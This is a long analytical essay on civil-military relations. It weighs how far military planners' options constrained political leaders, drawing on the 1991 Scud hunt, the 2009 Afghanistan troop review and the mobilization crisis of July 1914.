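Hoyt (2000) points out that the 1999 edition followed several prominent critiques in political science journals. These included Bendor and Hammond's article and David Welch's *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992), which reviewed Models II and III after two decades and criticized both. Model II is hard to assess because a single crisis rarely settles whether it is right. If the navy imposes a blockade following its usual procedures, an observer can say that routine determined the blockade or that the president wanted one.

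A change of leader is more informative. Suppose a new government with different aims takes over, but the generals, plans and equipment stay the same. If plans follow policy, the military options should begin to change soon after the new ministers ask for different ones. If organizations determine the options, the new ministers should see much the same ones as their predecessors for a year or two.

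The most useful cases are ones in which a leader asked, in time, for something the forces could have done in principle. Documents from before the outcome must show that the leader wanted it, and there must have been enough time to prepare the option before the decision was due, preferably according to someone other than the military staff. What happened next is then evidence for one view or another.

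| What happened after the leader asked | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The staff produced roughly what the leader wanted, without a struggle | Leaders decide, and existing plans mattered little |
| The staff resisted and complied when the leader insisted | Krasner is right, as long as the leader has attention to spare |
| The staff tried in earnest and ran out of time | Prepared plans limit the choice, and outsiders' estimates were too hopeful |
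| The staff called it impossible, and later evidence shows that it was not | The leader lacked good information rather than an option |
| The forces did something else under the same name | The limit lay in execution |

A case from the 1991 Gulf War nearly fits this test. Iraq was firing Scud missiles from mobile launchers at Israel and Saudi Arabia. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who ran the campaign from US Central Command, thought the missiles did little military harm. His command had no proven way to find launchers in thousands of square miles of desert, and he wanted to use his aircraft to finish the war. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, cared most about keeping Israel out of the war. He overruled the command, saying that "the Defense Department will do as I tell them".

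The command hunted for the launchers. Schwarzkopf complained of interference and fended off larger changes to the bombing plan, and his headquarters resisted rival proposals from Special Operations Command. Israel stayed out of the war, but Allison and Zelikow call the military results "disappointingly modest".

They tell the story to illustrate Model II, but Krasner could use it to support his view too. If Cheney wanted Israelis to see a serious effort, he got it within days, over a famous general's objections, but if he wanted the launchers destroyed, he didn't get that. The effort may have failed because the routines were missing, because the command was reluctant, or because a truck in a desert is very hard to find. The rejected proposals from Special Operations Command come closest to separating these explanations, because if willing people had been sent and had done much better, that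 would have pointed to reluctance. A researcher using the case would have to establish what Cheney had asked for before looking at the outcome.

Requests that leaders never made are harder to use as evidence. A prime minister who does not ask for a boarding operation may not want one, in which case the plans have not constrained her. But she may have kept quiet because an adviser told her the navy would never agree, and then the adviser influenced the choice more than her policy or the navy's plans did.

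## The view that whoever drafts the options steers the choice

A prime minister who wants to know whether her navy could seize a group of minelayers within ten days has to ask the navy. In the third view, this dependence on the military limits leaders more than routine does. Planners know of more options than they present, or could prepare more if they wanted to, and a leader will struggle to order an option nobody has offered her.

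### Why a leader cannot easily check the experts

Economists describe a similar problem between a car owner and a mechanic. The owner (the principal) wants a working car, and the mechanic (the agent) knows what is wrong with it. The owner cannot tell whether the gearbox needs replacing unless he pays a second mechanic to take it apart. *Armed Servants* (Feaver 2003) applies this principal-agent model to civilians and the military. Officers "work" when they try to do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences instead. Their choice depends partly on whether they expect civilians to catch them and punish them for shirking.

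Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer gains 3 by leaving out an option he dislikes and loses 10 if the president finds out and punishes him. If the chance of punishment is 20 percent, his expected loss is 2, so he is better off leaving the option out. At 40 percent, his expected loss rises to 4, which is more than he gains. But if the president discovers 40 percent of omissions and punishes only half of them, the chance of punishment is still 20 percent, and the officer benefits from the omission.

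Checking military advice takes a lot of work because the surest way to disprove a claim that an operation would take a month is to plan it independently. Punishing officers for slanted advice is also politically risky. Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, reports that during the Iraq War an average of 76 percent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military, against 40 percent for the presidency. A president who publicly overrules a general can expect many voters to believe the general. Payne adds that most real cases of shirking are ambiguous. An officer whose advice turns out to be slanted can nearly always say, often truthfully, that it was his honest judgement.

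### How a menu can favour one choice

The simplest way for those who draft a president's options to keep him from choosing one is to leave it out. James Steinberg, deputy national security adviser to Bill Clinton, recalled that in the late 1990s the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against al-Qaeda. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes 2016), which draws on interviews with former officials and commanders, reports that Clinton's administration handed most of the work to the CIA instead. When George W. Bush was considering an intervention in Darfur, his military advisers would not discuss options without a formal request. Civilians assumed such a request would leak and never made one.

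Planners can also present an option on terms that no leader will accept. In 1992 military planners estimated that intervening in Bosnia would take 400,000 troops, and the figure "paralyzed" the Clinton administration. The estimate may have been sincere, since officers learn that it is safer to ask for too many troops than too few. But civilians who suspect padding tend to cut whatever they are asked for, and planners learn to expect it. *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks*, by a former White House official in The National Interest, describes a planner who needs 50,000 troops and asks for 100,000 because the White House will halve any number. After a few rounds, nobody in the White House can tell which figures are inflated.

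Drafters can also place the option they prefer between one that looks too weak and one that looks absurdly large. A former State Department official complained to Davidson and her co-authors that the military offers two choices, "nonintervention or World War III".

The bias can arise without anyone intending it. Munson's review in War on the Rocks suggests that when Barack Obama asked what could be done about Syria, the Department of Defense could put together the cleanest options by itself, while diplomacy was a messy process involving many others. Many civilian departments have no planning staff, so a president who asks everyone for ideas will probably get the most developed ones from the Pentagon.

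The political scientists Barry Posen and Jack Snyder, in books published in 1984, gave reasons why officers might prefer offensive plans. An army that attacks can follow its own timetable instead of reacting to the enemy's. An offensive plan also justifies a larger force and leaves civilians less to interfere with once it starts. If they are right, the options officers draft should include many large operations that the military would run from start to finish, and few small ones that a minister could adjust from day to day. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, shows that many European politicians and much of the public shared the officers' belief in attack before 1914. Civilians who share a belief with their generals are unlikely to notice which plans are missing because of it.

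### Options first or goals first

In *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, the political scientist Janine Davidson (2013) explains why presidents and their military advisers so often frustrate each other, without assuming that anyone is scheming. She calls the result a "broken dialogue". Civilians want to see options before they settle on a goal, because they need to know what achieving it would take. Planners want the goal first, because they cannot work out forces and timetables without knowing what the operation is for. General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that politicians are "hard-wired to ask for options first and then reverse-engineer objectives", and that the military is hard-wired to do the opposite.

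The president and the generals can each follow their training and still feel cheated. Davidson and colleagues note that planners short of time often work out only one course of action thoroughly and add a "high" and a "low" variant in less detail. A president who wanted three different ideas gets three versions of one and concludes that the generals are managing him. The generals have spent weeks making sure the main course would work, and they think the president will not say what he wants.

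This makes the principal-agent account harder to test, because a planner with no time may present the same options as one with an agenda. Better evidence would be an option that the drafters had, or could easily have produced, but withheld. The 2009 American review of the war in Afghanistan provides at least one example.

### The 2009 Afghanistan review

Obama and his commanders were suspicious of each other before the main review began. In February he approved 17,000 of the 30,000 troops they had requested. According to White House sources in Global Issues' *US-AFGHANISTAN* (2009), the commander in Kabul had been unable to tell Obama how he would use them all. Obama later added 4,000 more.

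That summer the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, gave a new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, 60 days to assess the war and say what he needed. *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (Brand, 2013) describes how a small, secretive team worked out how many more troops to request. One calculation, based on theories about how many troops a counterinsurgency needs, gave about 40,000. Another, based on regional commanders' requests, gave about 45,000. The planners took this agreement as confirmation, but the figures did not measure need alone. The team had told the regional planners to ask for the bare minimum, and its own ideal total of 480,000 troops and police was out of reach for years.

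McChrystal had six options in August and cut them to three for a briefing to senior officers on 25 September. He thought the smallest had a high risk of failure and recommended the middle one. General David Petraeus, who oversaw the war from US Central Command, had suggested including the largest, eight brigades. Hardly anyone involved thought the president could agree to it. Accounts of the options differ, partly because the options changed during the autumn. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* gives the lowest as no extra troops.

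| Menu | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal's briefing, 25 September | 11,000 trainers and support troops | About 43,000 | Eight brigades plus support troops | Brand |
| Press report of the request | None | 40,000 | Far more than 40,000 | ABC News |
| Military options in the autumn review | 20,000 | 40,000 | 85,000 | Davidson and colleagues |
| The White House's own options | 20,000 to 25,000 | About 30,000 | About 40,000 | Brand |

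The 20,000-troop option nearly failed to reach the president. Woodward recounts in *Obama's Wars* that Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force focused on raids and on training Afghans. McChrystal's headquarters answered in two pages that this would not work. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then sketched a version with 10,000 special forces and 10,000 trainers. The chairman, Admiral Michael Mullen, refused to let it leave the Pentagon, telling Cartwright, "We're not providing that." Cartwright replied that he had a duty to give advice when asked, and he had already taken the idea to Biden's staff. When Obama heard about it, he ordered Gates and Mullen to present it.

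A senior officer tried to keep an option from the president, but failed because a second officer, Cartwright, disagreed and had legal authority to advise the president directly. A president without such an adviser might never have known what to ask for.

Obama still did not think he had a real choice. On 26 October he told Gates and Hillary Clinton, the Secretary of State, "We have 40,000 and nothing." He wanted a short surge with a way out, and asked why 15,000 to 20,000 troops would not be enough. Four days later he complained to the Joint Chiefs that he had "one option that was framed as three options". Gates sent him an alternative the same day, with three brigades and 30,000 to 35,000 troops.

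The Gazette's *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge* reports that on 11 November the president looked at charts of options that were still slower than he had requested. Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Inside the Situation Room* (2009) describes him holding up a graph of troop numbers and saying, "I want this pushed to the left." On 1 December he announced 30,000 more troops, who would start coming home after 18 months.

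On troop numbers, the drafters got most of what they wanted, although the final figure looks like a compromise. By Woodward's account, Gates reckoned that at least 5,000 of the 40,000 troops McChrystal requested could not reach Afghanistan for about a year and that allies could supply another 5,000, which left 30,000 Americans. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, thought this outcome was bound to happen, because "no Democratic president can go against military advice", especially advice he had asked for.

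Obama had more success with the purpose and length of the operation. He narrowed the aim from defeating the Taliban to disrupting them, and he got a date for the start of withdrawal. He also rejected a plan to expand the Afghan army and police to 400,000. His staff had asked where that figure came from and learned that it rested on a standard ratio of one soldier or policeman for every 40 to 50 people. The planners had applied the ratio to the whole country, although the insurgency was mostly confined to Pashtun areas. This is a fairly clear case of a leader catching a doubtful estimate in time to act on it, but the questioning took weeks, and in a two-week crisis he might have had to accept the number.

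Both detailed accounts have a slant. Woodward relied on documents and interviews with senior officials, and the reviewer of *Obama's Wars* in Strategic Studies Quarterly warns that the book is not a comprehensive account of the decision. Brand was McChrystal's command historian and plainly admired him. He was not on the team, so he had to reconstruct the troop calculations from interviews.

### The officers' reply

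Officers answer that a narrow set of options often reflects what is physically possible. McChrystal's planners believed that Afghanistan's poor transport links allowed about one new brigade every three months. The four-brigade and eight-brigade options were therefore identical for the first year, which made the larger one nearly useless to a president who wanted quick results. Petraeus had a respectable reason for adding the larger option, even though it could look like a decoy. The planners had wrongly been calling 43,000 troops "fully resourced". They also thought it was not their job to drop an option because politicians would dislike it.

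The later deployment suggests that the transport limit was real. The original plan would have moved 43,000 troops in 12 to 15 months, or roughly 2,900 to 3,600 a month. Obama demanded more speed, and Brand reports that all 30,000 troops had arrived by September 2010. That is about 3,300 a month, within the planners' range, so most of the time saved came from sending fewer units.

Some apparent tricks arise because every officer knows things that few civilians do. Combat troops need helicopters, medical evacuation, engineers and supplies, and the Pentagon calls the people who provide them "enablers". Late in the review, it asked for 4,500 enablers on top of the agreed total. Obama took this as another attempt to raise the number and said, "I'm done with this!" Gates later wrote that he came closer to resigning that day than at any other time in office. The two sides also meant different things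 by risk. Civilians tend to assume that sending fewer troops means fewer casualties, while officers expect a larger force to win sooner and lose fewer people.

The officers' best argument is that their guidance was out of date. When Obama met the Joint Chiefs on 30 October, well into the second month of the review, General George Casey, the head of the army, still understood the mission to be defeating the Taliban. McChrystal had based his troop request on that mission. Casey told the president that disrupting the Taliban instead would make "a big difference" to the number of troops. If the planners were working toward a goal the president had dropped, it is unfair to accuse them of inflating the figure, but this does not excuse Mullen's attempt to block the smaller option.

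The same problem lasted much longer in Syria. Davidson and colleagues describe how the Pentagon ran its crisis planning procedure for two years from March 2011, while the White House never formally said it meant to intervene. Options became useless as the country broke up. After 25 months, Dempsey set out five options in a short public letter to a senator, each with its own end state, costs and risks. The letter was much closer to what civilians had wanted, but it depended on two years of staff work. In other crises, civilians have told commands not to plan at all, for fear of leaks. One retired officer remembered the exchange that followed: "Well, we don't have a plan because you prevented us from planning!"

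Civilians can also influence which options they are offered. Chavez and Gannon (2023), using data on US operations from 1989 to 2021, find that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tend to use higher-technology forces. They argue that vulnerable presidents shift the range of acceptable options toward such forces to avoid casualties and control how an operation looks. One method Payne identifies in Bush's and Obama's handling of Iraq is "stacking the deck", or arranging for the military to recommend what the president already wants.

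Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's Secretary of Defense, put civilian deputies on the planning staff at Central Command and bargained its commander down from an invasion force of 385,000 to one of 145,000, with 130,000 in reserve. He disliked the force requirements that the computerized deployment schedule produced, so he told the planners to work without one. General Eric Shinseki, then head of the army, said publicly that stabilizing the country would take several hundred thousand troops. Rumsfeld rejected the estimate, and the other chiefs sidelined Shinseki. Civilians had taken over much of the drafting, and the president went to war with a plan that only one of the Joint Chiefs had declined to endorse.

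## Did mobilization plans take the decision from civilians in 1914?

Unlike Rumsfeld, most European ministers before 1914 left war plans to the general staffs, and several learned what their armies had prepared only during the crisis that summer. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. By the evening of 1 August all four of these large powers had ordered their armies to mobilize.

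| Date | What governments ordered |
|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Austria-Hungary mobilizes against Serbia only. Russia approves a partial mobilization in principle and begins secret preparations |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | The Tsar approves general mobilization, cancels it in the evening and orders a partial one |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization at 6 p.m. |
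| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. Germany begins preliminary measures and sends ultimatums to Russia and France |
| 1 August | France and Germany mobilize. Germany declares war on Russia |

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1963 that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. *Military Doomsday Machine* (Herwig 2011) calls this argument specious because the generals' pleas had no effect until the politicians had decided on war. But Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany each faced a different military problem, and the answer is not the same for all three.

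### Why armies needed timetables

Continental armies kept only part of their wartime strength in peacetime. When a government ordered mobilization, reservists travelled to their depots to collect uniforms and rifles, and officials took horses from farms. Several days later the completed units boarded trains for the frontier. In August 1914 Germany used about 11,000 trains to move more than two million men in 13 days.

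According to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), a single German army corps needed 6,010 railway cars, grouped into 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. Trains crossed the Rhine bridge at Cologne about every ten minutes, so one corps would occupy the bridge for more than 23 hours, not counting its supply trains. To send the corps somewhere else, the staff would need 140 slots on another line, where other units already held them. They would also have to find platforms long enough to unload guns, arrange food, water and coal along the way, and return the empty wagons in time for the next corps.

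German railway planners drew up a new deployment plan every year, which took effect on 1 April. A staff that started on a wholly new deployment in August would have needed months to finish it to the usual standard. The Russian staff had to plan for longer journeys. By Tuchman's figures, the average Russian soldier had to travel 700 miles, four times as far as the average German.

Generals told ministers that even a short delay would be disastrous. On 31 July Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every day it delayed mobilizing. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could safely start mobilizing two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first, though at other times he wanted to move quickly.

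Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, estimates how much a government could gain by starting to mobilize in secret. During the crisis the other side usually noticed within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so the most anyone could gain was about two to four days. He argues that this lead seemed decisive only because people generally believed in attacking. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders, who could have given up a few days at much less risk. On this account, the timetables put ministers under pressure because of what they and their generals believed about war.

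### Russia's partial mobilization

Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, so on 24 July he asked for a mobilization in only four military districts: Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. The chief of the general staff, General Nikolai Yanushkevich, had held his post for less than five months. Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the mobilization section, told him that Russia had no plan for a partial mobilization, but Yanushkevich let the ministers believe it was possible. The Tsar approved it in principle on 25 July. On 28 July, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, Russia announced that it would mobilize the four districts.

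By then the staff's specialists had convinced Yanushkevich of their objections to partial mobilization. The Warsaw district bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, so leaving it out would weaken any attack on Austria-Hungary, and including it would alarm Germany. The districts also shared railways and drew reservists from one another. General Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, warned the Tsar that the staff would need a long time to restore normal conditions after a partial mobilization. Yanushkevich told Sazonov that general mobilization "could not be put into operation" once the partial one had started.

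The Tsar signed orders for both partial and general mobilization on 29 July and agreed that evening to send the general one. Dobrorolsky was at the central telegraph office, ready to transmit it, when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop him. The Tsar had received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser and now wanted only partial mobilization. That order went out around midnight. The next morning Sazonov and the two generals tried to change the Tsar's mind by telephone, but he refused. That afternoon Sazonov argued with him at Peterhof for about an hour until he gave way. Yanushkevich had promised to smash his telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could cancel it again.

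Allison's statement that the Tsar could choose only full mobilization or none is wrong as it stands, because he chose a partial one and the army sent out the order. The order stayed in force for about 18 hours. Yanushkevich had said that the general mobilization that followed would collapse, but it did not. Russian troops were in East Prussia by mid-August, and Hamilton notes that their move into Galicia, in Austrian Poland, also came sooner than the other side expected. This is some evidence that the staff exaggerated, but it is not very strong, because the partial mobilization had hardly begun. After four or five days, the confusion might have been as bad as the generals said.

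Historians disagree about how far Russian officers misled the ministers. Van Evera cites L. C. F. Turner's work for the view that the officers overstated the difficulties of partial mobilization, but also refers readers to Dominic Lieven, who is more sympathetic to the staff. Van Evera suspects that the officers avoided preparing a partial plan because civilians might have used it. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and thought Russia would be in great danger if it had mobilized only in the south. If he is right, the officers had influenced the decision years earlier by not preparing that plan. But he has little direct evidence of their motives and infers them from their views on related subjects.

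Russia's general staff had certainly had time to plan a mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. In November 1912, during an earlier Balkan crisis, War Minister Vladimir Sukhomlinov had proposed such a mobilization, and the Tsar had agreed before the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, talked him out of it. Twenty months later the staff still had no plan for it, and no minister seems to have insisted on one, although the 1912 crisis had given them good reason to.

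Between 24 and 28 July, Sazonov lacked knowledge above all. He based his diplomacy on an option the army did not have, because its most senior officer had not told him it was unavailable. He also seems to have believed that Russia could begin a general mobilization in secret. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini describes the astonishment at the foreign ministry when the German ambassador arrived on 31 July carrying one of the red posters that called up the reservists.

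By 30 July Russia's lack of a plan for partial mobilization mattered less. On 27 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had told foreign ambassadors that Germany would not respond if Russia mobilized only in the south. On 29 July he told the Russians that it would. Van Evera thinks the German leaders decided to attack after hearing of the partial mobilization but before they knew of the general one, and he concludes that writers have overstated the importance of Russia's inflexible plans. A good plan for partial mobilization would have helped if Germany had kept to Jagow's first statement. After the 29th Sazonov could reasonably believe that partial mobilization would bring war just as surely as general mobilization, and he no longer wanted the partial one.

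### Austria-Hungary's divided army

Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had planned for flexibility. He might have to fight Serbia in the south, Russia in the north-east, or both, so he divided the army into three groups. One would stay on the Serbian border and a much larger one would go to Galicia to face Russia. The third, of about a dozen divisions, would help to crush Serbia if Russia stayed out of the war and join the army in Galicia if Russia came in.

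The arrangement worked only if Conrad knew early enough which war he was fighting. He had said he needed to know by about the fifth day of mobilization. The first day was 28 July, and Russia announced its partial mobilization the same day. Conrad sent the third group south anyway. On 31 July, the fourth day, he asked the head of his railway section, Johann Straub, to turn the trains round and send them to Galicia. Straub answered that this would cause chaos and the troops would have to finish their journey to the Serbian border and board again there. They spent part of August on the Danube before travelling north, and many arrived after the fighting in Galicia had started.

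The German general staff had been pressing Conrad to concentrate on Russia. Hamilton describes "frantic appeals" from Moltke, after which Austria-Hungary broke off its campaign without defeating Serbia. It then lost a third of its forces in a badly managed offensive in Galicia.

Conrad had a suitable plan and could have used it if he had decided a day or two earlier. By 29 July he had good reason to expect Russia to fight. Norman Stone, who in the 1960s studied how the Austro-Hungarian and German staffs dealt with each other, blamed Conrad's determination to attack Serbia more than the railways. The case is a warning that leaders can lose the benefit of a flexible plan by waiting, as the ministers did in the invented minelaying crisis. It is less relevant to civilian control, because Conrad was choosing where to fight a war that the politicians had already started.

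Austria-Hungary's politicians started the war with Serbia before the army was ready. On 26 July Conrad, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, that he could not invade until about 12 August. Conrad would have preferred to delay the declaration of war until then, but Berchtold feared that other governments would use the two weeks to arrange a compromise, and Austria-Hungary declared war on the 28th. Conrad had asked for war for years, and the civilians had turned him down. Herwig uses him as an example of a general whose advice had no effect until ministers wanted the same thing.

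Austria-Hungary had no plan to take Belgrade and stop there, and this gap might have mattered. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum, decided that it removed any reason for war, and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a pledge and then negotiate. Britain made a similar proposal the next day. Belgrade lay just across the river from Austro-Hungarian territory, but Conrad had planned his main attack from Bosnia, further west. He might have improvised a separate operation against the city, but neither he nor Berchtold wanted to, because they meant to destroy Serbia's power for good. Nobody in Vienna was asking for a more limited plan, so it is hard to blame the lack of one.

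### The Kaiser's wish to march east

The Kaiser signed the German mobilization order at about five in the afternoon on 1 August. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, who thought Britain was offering to stay neutral, and to keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. Hoping this was true, the Kaiser ordered the whole army sent east. Moltke replied that this would produce "a disorganized mob of armed men" without supplies. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, the chief of staff during the victories of 1866 and 1870, would have given him a different answer. Moltke recorded the conversation a few months later, after losing his post, and had reasons to present himself as the only one who had stayed calm.

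The Kaiser won part of the argument, although people who tell the exchange as a story about rigid plans usually stop before this point. The army would deploy in the west as planned and then wait. An aide telephoned the division at Trier and told it not to enter Luxembourg, where it was supposed to seize the railways that evening. A small party had already occupied a station across the border, and other soldiers soon arrived to bring it back. Moltke refused to sign the written confirmation of the halt. The government told London that the deployment had to continue for technical reasons, but that German troops would not cross the French frontier before the evening of 3 August.

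At about eleven that night, a message from King George V explained that there had been a misunderstanding and Britain had made no such offer. The Kaiser told Moltke he could now do as he liked, and the troops went into Luxembourg. The Kaiser had therefore stopped an attack for several hours over his chief of staff's objections, and let it proceed once the diplomatic reason for stopping it was gone. He could not have the eastern deployment he asked for, but it would not have been useful without French neutrality.

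Until the spring of 1913, the German General Staff could have offered the Kaiser something close to the eastern deployment he requested in 1914. It had updated an eastern plan each year alongside the western one, but dropped it when the new mobilization year began that April. Moltke and his colleagues no longer thought that Germany could fight Russia without fighting France, and did not want to spend time on a plan they would never use. The Kaiser's request suggests that he either did not know about this change or had forgotten it.

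Officers argued afterwards about whether the railways could have done what the Kaiser wanted. Moltke's reply offended General Hermann von Staabs, who had run the railway section before the war. In a 1925 book, Staabs used charts and timetables to argue that, with notice on 1 August, the railways could have taken four of the seven western armies east by 15 August and left three to defend the border with France. His claim is more plausible than it may sound, because reservists first had to reach their units and the main movement to the frontiers did not start until about 6 August. Van Evera also accepts that German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty.

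But Staabs had his railwaymen's reputation to defend, and he had years to do a calculation that Moltke's staff would have had to do in a few days. He also described moving four armies, whereas the Kaiser had asked to move all of them. Even if the trains had arrived on time, the armies would have faced poor roads in Russian Poland and railways mostly of a different gauge. Moltke had written before the war that an offensive against Russia would be "an interminable affair".

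Germany could not have deployed solely to the east on 1 August, but it could possibly have managed a large, untidy eastern deployment within two weeks. Whether this would have limited the war depended on France. Van Evera believes the war might have stayed in eastern Europe if Germany had kept the plan of Moltke's uncle, the Kaiser's first chief of staff, to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Some of his own evidence makes this doubtful. The French general staff had concluded in 1912 that a war beginning in the Balkans would give France and its allies their best chance of victory. On 29 July 1914 the French president, Raymond Poincaré, reportedly said that it would be "a great pity" to avoid war, because conditions would never be better. A French government that thought this way might not have stayed out of the war while the German army was in Poland.

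### The secret of Liège

Germany's plan to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège is stronger evidence that plans took decisions from civilians. The German army needed the city's railway junction, bridges and tunnels to move through Belgium. Moltke thought he could take them intact only by surprise, before the Belgians had dug in between the forts. The plan therefore required units of the standing army to attack soon after the order to mobilize, long before the rest of the army was ready.

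Other countries could mobilize and then keep their armies at the frontier while diplomats talked. On 31 July the Tsar promised the Kaiser that his troops would do nothing provocative as long as negotiations continued. Germany could not wait without losing its chance to take Liège, and probably the campaign in France. The staff kept the planned attack on Liège so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know of it. According to Van Evera, the navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, did not know either, and perhaps even the Kaiser did not.

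Bethmann had known for some time that the army would cross Belgium, but not that it had to start so soon. He was trying to keep Britain out of the war, and an invasion of Belgium was likely to bring Britain in. Sazonov's ignorance about partial mobilization lasted a few days, until the specialists spoke up, whereas Bethmann had been in office for five years. He wrote in his memoirs that in all that time politicians had never taken part in a council to debate the war plans.

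Jack Snyder considers this lack of supervision the main reason for the plan's rigidity. He argues that civilians regarded war planning as the general staff's own business, so the army could "indulge its strategic preferences" for a quick, decisive attack. This combines two of the views of how plans limit leaders. The politicians had the authority to demand another plan, but the officers who drafted the only one had made sure the politicians knew little about it.

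Ignorance was only part of the problem, because some of these leaders were willing to go to war. Moltke told Jagow in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight while it could still win, as Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Jagow wrote on 18 July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not "shirk" one if the chance came. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Van Evera judges that the German leaders ranked a war against only France and Russia above peace, and peace above a war that included Britain. If so, they began looking seriously for a way out only after 29 July, once it was clear that Britain would probably fight, which left them very few days.

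### Whether a Schlieffen plan existed

Most accounts of German planning begin with Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, who proposed a huge sweep through Belgium and northern France in a memorandum dated December 1905. Historians long treated the campaign of 1914 as a weakened version of this plan. In 1999 the American historian and former army officer Terence Zuber argued in the journal *War in History* that there was never a Schlieffen plan. The memorandum relied on divisions the army did not have, and Zuber read it as a case for enlarging the army. He thought Schlieffen intended to wait for the enemy and counter-attack, and that German generals invented the masterplan after the war so that they could blame Moltke for spoiling it.

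Zuber's article started a dispute that lasted more than a decade. Most specialists accepted that earlier writers had exaggerated the importance of one memorandum, but few accepted that Schlieffen had no plan for a great offensive in the west. In 2006 a group of German historians published surviving deployment instructions for 1893 to 1914. These were better evidence than the memoirs both sides had relied on, and they confirm that the staff once kept separate deployments for west and east.

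Terence Holmes, one of Zuber's main critics, believes that Schlieffen's plan existed but was meant for a war against France alone. According to Michael Belil's summary in The Strategy Bridge, an online military journal, Schlieffen wanted 48.5 corps for the attack, which would have left nothing for the east. Moltke attempted the same attack in a two-front war with 34 corps, about 30 percent fewer, and hoped that speed and surprise would make up for the missing troops. Snyder disagrees with Holmes and argues that Schlieffen's plan always assumed that France and Russia would fight together.

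Whoever is right, the staff had only one deployment ready for the Kaiser on 1 August. But responsibility for that depends on who is right. If Holmes is, Moltke was not bound by an inherited plan, since within eight years he had adapted his predecessor's ideas to a different war, added the surprise attack on Liège, and dropped the eastern alternative.

In *War Planning 1914*, which he edited with Herwig, Hamilton describes constant revision of the war plans. This is a good reason to doubt that officers were bound by their own plans, but ministers had no part in most of the revisions. Changing a plan was also much easier in peacetime. Conrad reversed himself on 31 July, after the trains had started, and his men spent weeks travelling to the wrong front and back.

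### Losing control or accepting war

Trachtenberg made the best-known case against the idea that civilians lost control in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He argues that political leaders understood that general mobilization would lead to war. Sazonov supported it on 30 July because he had concluded, after Germany's warning the day before, that war was coming anyway. The generals gave him military reasons for acting quickly, but they did not trick him or take the decision from him. In Berlin, Bethmann resisted the soldiers' demands for preliminary measures until 31 July because he wanted Russia to mobilize first, so that the German public, and perhaps Britain, would blame Russia.

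Much of the evidence fits Trachtenberg's argument. On the evening of 29 July, the Tsar cancelled the general mobilization and said that he refused to be responsible for a monstrous slaughter, so he plainly knew what he was doing. Bethmann could not have waited for Russia to mobilize first if the timetable had determined his decisions. The argument is weaker on the details that ministers did not know. A chancellor may understand that mobilization means war without knowing that it means an attack on Liège within days.

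Moltke also interfered in diplomacy. On 30 July, while Bethmann was urging Vienna to negotiate, Moltke advised the Austro-Hungarians to mobilize against Russia at once. Berchtold, who was glad to have the advice, is said to have asked who was in charge in Berlin. Bethmann had lost control of Germany's message to Vienna, but no timetable required Moltke to send his advice.

Herwig emphasizes how few people made these decisions, usually five to ten in each capital. All of them knew they were taking risks. His claim that the generals achieved nothing until the politicians had decided on war is too strong for Russia. On 30 July Sazonov and the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, were repeating arguments about delay and danger that they could only have learned from the general staff. The politicians made the choice relying mostly on what the soldiers had told them.

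Italy is better evidence for Herwig's side. It was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, and its leaders had promised to send an army to the Rhine if war came. The foreign minister, Antonio di San Giuliano, and the prime minister, Antonio Salandra, decided that Austria-Hungary had provoked the war and that the treaty did not apply. They declared neutrality and kept the army at home. Nobody had told the chief of staff, Alberto Pollio, what the treaty required, and as late as April 1914 he was offering the Austrians troops. The ministers could ignore the plans because they did not want to fight and nobody was about to attack them.

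Civilians elsewhere also changed what their armies did. On 30 July the French government ordered its covering troops to stay about ten kilometres behind the frontier, so that nobody could accuse France of starting the war. Joffre disliked the order but obeyed it. Britain's staff had prepared to send six infantry divisions to France. The Cabinet did not decide on war until 4 August, and at first it sent only four divisions and kept two at home. Both governments kept their army's plan and changed one part of it, which is much easier than sending an army in the opposite direction.

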